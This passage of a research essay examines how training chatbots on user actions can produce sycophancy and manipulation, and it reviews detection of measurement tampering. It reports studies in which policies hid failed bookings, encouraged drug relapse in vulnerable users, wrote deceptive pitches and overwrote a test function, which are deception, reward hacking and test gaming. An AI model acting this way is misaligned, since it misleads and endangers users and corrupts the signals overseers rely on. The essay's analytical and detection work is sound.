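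Even if a flawless test found no teasers without ChatGPT's system prompt, training could still be their cause. If OpenAI trained a model on conversations from its website, those conversations began with that prompt, and the model could have learned to write teasers only when the prompt was present.

The quick fix also doesn't show whether the behaviour came from training or the system prompt, because an instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. OpenAI used a system prompt to restrain GPT-4o in April 2025, while blaming the flattery on training. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a user stopped a similar habit by telling ChatGPT never to end with a question. OpenAI's wording is slight evidence against the system prompt as the cause, because it had openly called a change in January 2026 a "system prompt update" and did not use those words in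 March.

A changed instruction is the more likely immediate trigger. If so, user actions could explain why OpenAI kept an instruction with this effect.

### How an A/B test optimises

A company that releases whichever version wins an A/B test is also optimising for user actions, as GitHub did when it chose releases by acceptance rate. The versions may differ in training, system prompt or another setting. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on a question after observing that users preferred faster responses, according to its release notes. OpenAI says it bases such changes on continuing experiments.

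Suppose five candidates differ in the share of users who return the next day. The standard deviation in that share is 0.1 percentage points from differences in usefulness and 0.3 points from differences in eagerness to keep chatting. If the two effects are independent and normally distributed, the candidate with the highest return rate will beat the average by about 0.37 points, of which about 0.33 comes from eagerness and 0.04 from usefulness.

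OpenAI's procedure for the April update could have produced this kind of imbalance. The models that reached the A/B test had all scored near the top for intelligence and safety, so they probably differed little in either. They could differ more in personality, so the test results would have depended largely on that.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it had made few choices about which version to release, while training could draw on millions of user comparisons a day. A handful of choices is unlikely to create an elaborate habit, but it can easily preserve one that appeared for some other reason. For example, an employee might add a system prompt instruction to keep conversations flowing, and the company might keep the new version because it drew more follow-up messages. The teasers would then have come from the system prompt and survived because of user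 actions. OpenAI says its A/B tests track "usage patterns", but it has not said whether it tested the teasers this way.

### Is returning a sign of usefulness?

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold users' attention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But the 2025 statement also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

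These statements can all be true of a company that selects flattering models. HH could win on users' daily return rate even if nobody at OpenAI looked at session length.

Returning to ChatGPT is better evidence of usefulness than clicking on a headline, because the user already knows the product and could easily try a competitor. Someone who gets bad code all week will probably go elsewhere. But people also return out of habit, for company, or because yesterday's answer failed. Counting daily returns gives more weight to someone who wants reassurance about a relationship every night than to someone whose tax question ChatGPT answered completely and who may have no reason to open it the next day.

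HH is the clearest counterexample. Users returned to it more often, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days as a mistake. The company could reply that the test was too short, and that people would have tired of the flattery over several months. That is possible, and it would be a reason to give monthly returns more weight than daily ones, but it would also mean that OpenAI had relied on a misleading daily figure when it made the decision.

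Research on heavy use gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, so the most frequent users are not reliably the ones who benefit most. ChatGPT may not have caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

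The two goals later came into conflict at OpenAI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside experts judged it safer. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A more useful product can bring that growth, but OpenAI cannot tell from return rates whether it did. It could check by asking a random sample of users whether they had done what they came to do, then comparing their answers with whether they returned.

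### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment on the flattery would be a training ablation, which repeats a training run with one component removed. OpenAI could retrain the April version once without the thumbs reward and once without the changes to memory, and measure sycophancy each time. Because OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused the flattery, it would also need to remove components in pairs. A separate ablation of the March version would remove the users' choices between responses.

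The teasers call for several kinds of evidence, because one test can give the same result under different explanations.

| Cause of the teasers | Original model, no system prompt | Original model, older system prompt | Retrained without user signals, original system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user signals taught a general habit | Teasers remain | Teasers remain | Teasers disappear |
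| Training on user signals taught a habit tied to ChatGPT's prompts | Teasers disappear | Teasers probably remain | Teasers disappear |
| A new instruction was enough | Teasers disappear | Teasers disappear | Teasers remain |

The outside test covers only the first of these experiments, and only if it used the models from before the fix. Its result counts against the first explanation but cannot distinguish between the other two. OpenAI could run all three experiments if it has kept the old models and prompts.

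Dated logs would also help. If teasers rose in several models within an hour of a prompt change, that change would be the obvious trigger. If they rose in each model on its own release date, training would be the more likely cause. Neither pattern would show whether OpenAI kept the teasers because they drew replies. Finding that out would require its A/B test records, including the measure used to decide each release.

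Some of these records may become public through the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight US states filed in October 2026. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. New York's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

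## What do experiments with simulated users show?

Outside researchers cannot retrain ChatGPT, but they can run an entire training process with language models as the users. This lets them control the reward and check whether the policy's answers are true. Two such studies found that policies learned to mislead simulated users. In most cases the users approved of the misleading answers, so the studies are better evidence that policies learn to win approval by deception than that they learn to provoke actions without earning approval.

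### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

The earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the policy to write more replies like the top ones and fewer like the bottom ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

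| Setting | Simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

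The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In the booking setting, users could not see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the policy reported the failure. The policy learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book, which resembles Composer's tendency to ask unnecessary questions.

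### How a policy singles out 2% of users

Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which most users gave such replies bad ratings. They called the remaining users "gameable". The policy saw notes about each user, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to give them such replies while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

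One policy, trained with 10% gameable users, told a man three days off methamphetamine to take a small dose to get through the week. When the researchers changed only his character traits, describing him as open to other ways of managing stress, the policy suggested ways to avoid a relapse.

Such a small group is enough because the policy can tell gameable users from the rest. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 3 points with gameable users and lowers it by 4 points with everyone else. A policy that treats all users alike gains from encouragement only if more than 57% of them are gameable. If it encourages only the gameable users, it gains 3 points from each and loses nothing with the others, however small the group is.

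The way training examples were chosen may have given gameable users more influence. If the examples came from the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations across all users, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, these users could supply nearly a third of the positive examples despite being only 2% of users. Real thumbs-up data could be skewed in the same way if the most dependent users press the button most often.

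The policy learned to target gameable users even when their notes did not describe them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the original model was more careful with users described as gullible. When the notes and opening messages contained no clue, the policy used the rest of the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

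### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in standard safety data, which consists of responses that people have compared for harmfulness. This had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

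In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to write harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because users gave their highest ratings to the most encouraging replies the judge allowed. Each round of training would then move the policy closer to the judge's limit and eventually past it. Discarding the replies past the limit would not teach the policy to avoid them, just as discarding Composer's broken tool calls did not teach it to stop making them.

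In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was a form of deception.

Standard safety tests missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and for two forms of sycophancy, changing quiz answers to match the user's guess and giving more praise to work the user claims to like. Policies trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the therapy policy trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the test scores, but the policy still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy.

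### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas, each of whom commented on both and chose one to buy, vote for or like.

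The first method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the version that most personas chose. The second, text feedback, does the same and also trains the model to predict the personas' comments. El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new sources per task. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the comparisons.

GPT-4o flagged a sales pitch if the pitch was likely to count as deceptive or unfair under American consumer law. It flagged a campaign statement or post for "disinformation" if the text contained any figure not in the source.

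| Task | Model | Win-rate gain in points (rejection / text feedback) | Flagged before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Sales | Llama | +6.3 / +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Elections | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
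| Social media | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Social media | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from about 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

The relative increases sound larger than they are. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 9 to 15 flagged pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen also gained almost no sales, so this was not a trade-off between honesty and sales. If each text counts as an independent observation, only Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is clearly too large to be chance.

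Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell even though the posts won more likes. Llama's original posts had contained unsupported figures far more often than Qwen's, so it had more room to improve. But the check counts a correct figure as disinformation if the model recalled it, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers. Llama may have become more accurate, or it may have used fewer figures.

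The paper's abstract also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

### Did deception produce the gains?

Deception can explain very little of Llama's gain in sales. Text feedback raised the share of flagged pitches by 0.32 percentage points. Even if all the extra flagged pitches turned certain losses into certain wins, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. The check may miss milder exaggeration, such as a vague claim about "high-quality materials", but most of the gain probably came from livelier or clearer writing. On social media, the extra flagged posts could account for up to 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point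 gain.

A test with real people supports the same reading. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated buyers. But at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been flagged. The test therefore shows that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people fall for the false ones.

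El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, though they came from only 38 people. If choices about the same product have a correlation of just 0.1, the result falls from 3.8 standard errors above an even split to about 2.3. The preference is probably still real, but less certain than it appears from the paper's figures.

El and Zou also repeated the training with personas described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models' average gains were about as large as before or larger, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

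### Approval by deception, or an action without approval?

Most of the behaviour Williams and colleagues found won users' real approval, at least at the time of the rating. A user who wrongly believes that a flight is booked is satisfied until they learn the truth. A user who wants permission to gamble is pleased to get it, much as some ChatGPT users liked GPT-4o's flattery. In the booking setting, the model can also avoid a bad rating by talking the user out of the trip or asking for more details, because both hide the failure.

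The simulation could not have produced a propensity shift, because every simulated user rated every reply. The policy could not make satisfied users more likely to leave a rating, so it could increase its reward only by raising the ratings.

El and Zou's personas also had to act every time, by choosing one of two texts, so a post would have earned nothing extra for doubling the number of readers who pressed "like". Their sales task resembles clickbait in that the persona buys before it can judge the product. In one example, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. A buyer might choose the case for that reason and be disappointed when it arrived. The social media task is harder to classify. A persona may like a post because it believes an invented death toll or because dramatic posts attract likes, and its choice doesn't show which.

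In the simulated conversations with Ash, longer messages came with more distress, which is closer to user action without approval. The best evidence of a propensity shift still comes from Meta's experiment with hearts, which involved real users.

### How realistic are the users and models?

Some simulated situations made it unusually hard for an honest policy to earn good ratings. In the booking setting, the tool failed every time, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking again. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. El and Zou, whose first set of personas included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, suggest that real users might reduce the misbehaviour because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

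Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of users has to be gameable. Their 2% result supports this if real conversations contain cues that identify those users. It does not show how often a deployed chatbot would behave this way.

Simulated users are particularly bad at imitating real users who lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At selected points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. In one example, the simulated customer asked about the price when the real one had written "busy". After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones.

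Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested corrected the average but made it too reluctant when playing people who had bought. Chen tested one service in one language, and another language model classified the messages. But misjudging who buys is a serious weakness in a simulated user, because an action-based reward depends on who acts and who walks away. A policy trained on simulated users who are too willing to act would learn that pressure works better than it does.

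Simulated users are more reliable for broad comparisons than for predicting individual judgements. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly. A simulated user's politeness can even change how difficult a task is. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling the simulated user to say "please", "thank you" and "sorry" less often moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band.

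Kirk and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem when they trained models on ratings that real people had given two years earlier. The trained models were more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user than the original model, and people preferred them.

The trained models were also small, and a larger model may have firmer safety training or may find better ways to deceive. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models, including GPT-5, as bidders for contracts from a simulated client. Each model reviewed a bidding session and rewrote its own instructions to do better. Although GPT-5's instructions did not mention deception, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. This supports the idea that competition encourages deception in larger models too. However,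 all six models had already made at least one false claim in at least 84% of their sessions, and the researchers did not train the models' parameters.

### Does the misbehaviour spread to other tasks?

El and Zou call their result "emergent misalignment", but the term usually means that training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour outside that task (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). El and Zou did not test for this. They checked each model only for misbehaviour within the task it was trained on, such as misleading sales pitches from the sales models.

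Williams and colleagues tested each policy in the settings it had not trained in, and some of the harmful behaviour carried over. The policy trained to give risky advice, for example, consistently lied about bookings. But the four settings are similar, since a misleading reply earns a good rating in each. The sycophancy tests showed no change, which suggests that the behaviour did not spread everywhere.

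This pattern fits research on models trained on openly harmful examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that such models behaved worst on prompts similar to their training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and bad behaviour. If training on user feedback works the same way, a chatbot that learns to mislead people about bookings is more likely to mislead them about refunds than to write insecure code.

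*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the main task, so stopping training early often prevented it. These models learned from harmful examples rather than user feedback. If misalignment appears at a similar point when models learn from user feedback, stopping early would be difficult for a company that keeps retraining its assistant on each day's user actions.

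## Is this measurement tampering, and can it be detected?

In the simulated booking experiment, users gave good ratings to a policy whose bookings had all failed. AI safety researchers study a similar problem called measurement tampering, in which a system makes measurements falsely indicate a good outcome, and they have built methods to detect it. These methods might help a developer who suspects that a rising copy rate doesn't reflect better answers, but only if provoking a copy is enough like tampering with a measurement.

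### The diamond in the vault

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard test problem, a set of short Python programs that each start with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may add, remove or disguise objects. Finally, three checks report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. None of the checks directly measures the outcome that matters, which is whether the diamond is still there.

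When all three checks pass, the program is a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if it is gone. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock left by the protector passes the hardness check, and the protector's code makes the other two checks pass whatever the vault contains.

Roger and colleagues divided the programs into a trusted set, where the checks always match the truth, and an untrusted set of harder programs, where they might not match it. In the training data, half of the untrusted programs passed all three checks, and a fifth of those were fake positives. A detector has to find the fake positives without any labelled examples of them.

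The split resembles what may happen in real training. Developers can follow what a system does while it imitates people, but they may lose track after reinforcement learning changes its behaviour.

### How well detectors work

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed the basic idea. A detector learns from cases without tampering why the diamond normally appears to be in place, then tests whether that reason still applies in a new case.

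Roger and colleagues started with a language model trained to predict the results of the checks. The model may need to work out whether the diamond is there, so they looked for that information in its internal activations, usually with a small classifier called a probe. They scored each method by how often it rated a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

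| Method | What it learns | Score on the vault data (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | To tell trusted programs from untrusted ones whose checks disagree | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | To tell trusted programs that pass every check from untrusted ones that pass every check | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | To predict when all checks pass, leaving out the untrusted programs in which they all did | 0.89 |

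The best method works because, in this dataset, disagreement between the checks is strong evidence of tampering that only partly succeeded. A probe that detects failed tampering can sometimes detect successful tampering too.

The results were worse on a dataset where the task was to judge whether code was correct and the measurements were test cases. On this dataset, none of the methods in the table beat the simplest baselines. Incorrect code often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so disagreement between the tests is weak evidence of tampering.

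Later work reported higher scores, but they still depended on the dataset. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran probing for evidence of tampering. It scored 0.985 on the vault data and 0.961 on a dataset of stories about AI systems that may deceive an auditor. They give the 2023 scores as 0.95 and 0.86, suspect that small differences in the starting models explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. Their own method came within 0.01 of the best score on the vault data without using the checks on untrusted programs. That could help against a system that tampers too skilfully to leave failed attempts.

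Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied a related task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others, then tried to detect when the models were following the faulty rule. The best detector averaged 0.936 on one model and 0.791 on another, and no detector worked on every task.

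Roger and colleagues wrote their fake positives by hand or generated them from prompts, so no policy had learned to evade the detectors. Policies do learn to tamper, though. In *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model earned rewards for solving programming problems. Within about 100 training steps it learned to overwrite the function that tested its answers, and it did so 79% of the time in evaluation. A developer can prevent this by moving the function out of the model's reach, but can't move a user's readiness to press a button out of reach.

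### Is provoking an action a form of tampering?

For a chatbot trained on copies, the recorded copy is the measurement, approval is the outcome, and the user is the measuring instrument.

There is a good case for calling it tampering when a policy provokes user actions. A later post by members of the same team, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, lists threatening annotators as an example of tampering, alongside faking a camera feed and disabling tests. The measuring instrument can therefore be a person, and a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving also manipulates that person, though more gently. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses an even broader definition, covering any optimisation that exploits the feedback channel for illusory gains, and goodbyes that collect hearts would fall under it.

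A policy that drifted into saying goodbye may lack the "intention" that Roger and colleagues say tampering requires. But NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that when models exploit loopholes in tests, the validity of the measurement depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent was. A heart that a user leaves out of politeness is equally misleading whether or not the policy meant to prompt it.

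A better objection is that copies are far too poor a measure of approval for the term "measurement tampering" to apply. Roger and colleagues reserve it for measurements so robust that they could not all fail together by chance, and the later post adds that they should be sufficient when nobody has tampered with them. If 60% of users approve and 5% of those copy, the log misses 95% of approvals before the policy has changed anything. The log is also accurate about what it records, since the user did copy the answer. On this view, the policy has merely exploited a weak proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) similarly describes user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation that a system can learn to exploit.

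The weak-proxy view fits most cases in this field better, including the copyable style and Meta's goodbyes. The false booking confirmations are closer to tampering, because the rating would have been a reasonable guide if the policy had not misinformed the rater. No definition settles every case. The team admits in its later post that it has not found a precise one, and a reader reviewing *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's online summary of its experiments, calls the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking "too slippery".

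Whether we call this measurement tampering doesn't affect users, but developers should care about the distinction because the detection methods rely on having several measurements and on those measurements being robust.

### When the policy changes the user

Recommender research has a separate term, "user tampering", for policies that influence users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines it as manipulating a user's opinions or preferences through recommendations to increase later engagement.

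They demonstrated it with a simulated news recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on posts from each of the other two sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts afterwards, up to a 75% chance.

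The policy learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then showed mostly opposing posts, although they drew few clicks, and spent the second half showing posts from the user's own side. Suppose eight opposing posts were enough to reach the limit. On average, they would draw 0.8 clicks and the other 22 posts would draw 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing 30 left-wing posts at the original rate would draw only 12. The policy did not do this with the centrist user, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

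Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the simulation shows what a policy can learn if people respond this way, but not how strongly real people do. Training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy, even though a much simpler policy earned similar rewards. The simpler policy recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best.

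Under their formal definition, a policy exploits user tampering if it acts differently from how it would have learned to act if its recommendations could not change users' later preferences. Meta's chatbot probably would not qualify. Users respond to a goodbye with a heart within seconds, so training would reward saying goodbye even if every user's preferences were fixed. A companion app that gradually made people dependent on it, so that they opened it more often, would qualify. Training that scores one response at a time gives little reward for such slow effects, but choosing which versions to release by how often users return does reward them.

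Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish this from tampering with the reward function. A recommender's reward still counts clicks as its designer intended, but the person clicking changes. They found that most proposed fixes for reward tampering do not apply to recommenders, because those fixes assume that the system's records are independent of the hidden thing it is trying to learn. A recommender's records are users' clicks, which depend on their preferences.

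### Where the comparison with the vault breaks down

A perfect detector of fake positives could completely miss a propensity shift. In the earlier example, the copyable style drew about 10 more copies per thousand responses than the baseline but satisfied 30 fewer users. Every copy came from a user who approved, so there were no fake positives. The policy gained by getting more of its satisfied users to act. It could gain almost nothing this way in the vault, because a diamond that is still there almost always passes all the checks.

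Users' signals also disagree in normal use. Someone who copies a recipe without sharing it leaves no evidence of tampering, so the method that worked best on the vault has no tampering evidence to learn from. User logs resemble the code dataset in this way, and the methods failed on that dataset.

Agreement between signals is also weak evidence that answers have improved. A travel assistant could end its answers with a neat day-by-day list and a promise to reveal a hidden beach tomorrow. Copies, shares and return visits might all rise without the advice getting any better. Suppose a change that doesn't improve the answers has a 10% chance of raising any one of these signals. If the signals responded independently, all three would rise only 0.1% of the time. If one stylistic habit drives all three, they could rise together close to 10% of the time. The reviewer of the team's online summary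 doubts that developers can build robust and redundant measurements for most important tasks, and user actions illustrate the difficulty.

Signals that move in opposite directions are more informative. With the therapy chatbot Ash, for example, messages grew longer while the predicted chance of users returning fell.

A chatbot developer's problem is in one way easier than the vault problem. Roger and colleagues assume that nobody can find out the truth about untrusted cases, but a chatbot developer can ask users whether a response served them well. The developer can ask this about responses from the newest policy too, and so collect a trusted set that covers exactly the outputs in doubt.

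Survey answers can still be wrong, because a user who mistakenly believes that a flight is booked will say that it is. The policy may also learn to influence the survey, particularly if the developer makes the answers part of the reward.

### Checking a new policy with a survey

A developer who wants to know why copying has risen could proceed as follows.

1. Assign users at random to the old and new policies over the same period, with the same buttons and the same response speed. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes product experiments in which a team thought users were reacting to what was on a screen, when some of the largest effects came from loading delays.
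2. Choose at random which responses to ask about, before the user has had a chance to act. Ask whether the response served the user well, and record separately whether the user copied it. For a booking or a piece of code, wait until the user has found out whether it worked.
3. For each policy, divide the share of all responses that users copied by the share that they approved of. In the running example, the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.07.
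4. Compare the texts. Count features such as length, lists, questions, farewells and requests to share, and see which have changed most. Rising "bye" rates at Meta and falling edit rates at Cursor were warnings of this kind. Then remove a suspicious feature from a random half of the new responses. If copying falls and approval does not, that feature was raising the propensity.

A higher ratio doesn't prove that the change was bad, but it shows that approval alone cannot explain the extra copies. If dissatisfied users also copy, the ratio includes copies from both them and satisfied users, and the developer has to match each survey answer to the log to tell the two groups apart.

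### How many answers the survey needs

To detect a fall in approval from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 60% to 57%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.245) / 0.0009, or about 4,230 answers per policy, in line with the earlier estimate. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 5,660. Detecting a one-point fall with an 80% chance takes about 37,800, so a survey of practical size will miss small losses, which can add up over many updates.

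If one user in ten answers, the developer has to ask users about 42,300 responses per policy, compared with the 700,000 it would need if it relied on unprompted ratings.

The formula assumes independent answers. The product team with the loading delays made the same assumption about clicks, and many of its apparently significant results turned out to be noise. If each user answers five times and the correlation between a user's answers is 0.3, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 9,300. Asking each user only once avoids this increase.

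A larger sample does not help if the two policies affect who answers the survey, which is itself a propensity shift. Suppose true approval is 60% under both policies and 10% of users normally respond. If 11.3% of dissatisfied users respond under the new policy because it annoys them more, the survey will show 57% approval. A one-tap question or a small payment can reduce the problem by getting more people to answer.

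Detecting the propensity shift takes far fewer answers than detecting the fall in approval. In the running example, approval would have to reach 80% to explain the extra copies by itself. With copy rates taken from millions of log entries, about 100 answers per policy would usually rule that out. If approval of Meta's chatbot stayed at 60%, about 220 independent answers for each version would usually have shown that it had not risen to the 77% needed to explain the extra hearts.

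## How can approval be estimated from biased records of actions?

A survey can show whether users approve of a new policy overall, but a reward model has to score every response, and a developer can't ask users about millions of them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate approval from a fixed set of logs that record how users responded to an earlier version of the system, called the logging policy. Correcting the bias in these logs is simple if the developer knows how readily each kind of output prompts an action. The logs don't contain that information, so every method needs an assumption or extra data to supply it.

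### Dividing by the propensity

For a response x, let p(x) be the share of users who approve and e(x) the action propensity, so that a share p(x)e(x) of users copy it. Let Y be 1 for a copy and 0 otherwise. If the developer knows e(x) and divides each Y by it, the average is

average of Y / e(x) = p(x)e(x) / e(x) = p(x)

Inverse propensity weighting can estimate approval from biased records of actions. In the earlier example, users approved of 60% of factual answers and copied half of those they approved of. They approved of 90% of conversational replies and copied 2% of those.

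| Per 1,000 responses | Copies | Approval if copies count as approvals | Propensity | Approval after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 300 | 30% | 0.50 | 300 / 0.50 = 600 (60%) |
| Conversational replies | 18 | 1.8% | 0.02 | 18 / 0.02 = 900 (90%) |

Naive training, which treats every missing copy as disapproval, puts the factual answers far ahead. Weighting restores the right order.

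The usual loss for a reward model's predicted approval q is −[Y* ln q + (1 − Y*) ln(1 − q)], where Y* is 1 if the user approved. To weight it, a developer replaces Y* with Y / e(x). A copied conversational reply then counts as 50 approvals and −49 disapprovals, and an uncopied one counts as a single disapproval. Over 1,000 replies, this gives 18 × 50 = 900 approvals and 982 − 18 × 49 = 100 disapprovals, which are the correct totals. Saito and colleagues used this inverse propensity weighting for recommenders, where the propensity is the chance that the user came across the item.

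Large weights make the estimate noisy. The number of copies among 1,000 conversational replies varies by about 4 from sample to sample, so the estimate of 900 approvals varies by about 210. The estimate of 600 approvals for factual answers varies by only about 29.

More data reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a wrong propensity. If the developer believes that 3% of satisfied users copy conversational replies, the estimate falls to 600 approvals. If the developer believes 1% do, the estimate is 1,800 approvals from 1,000 replies, which is impossible, so the developer can at least see the mistake.

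### Why two standard remedies fall short

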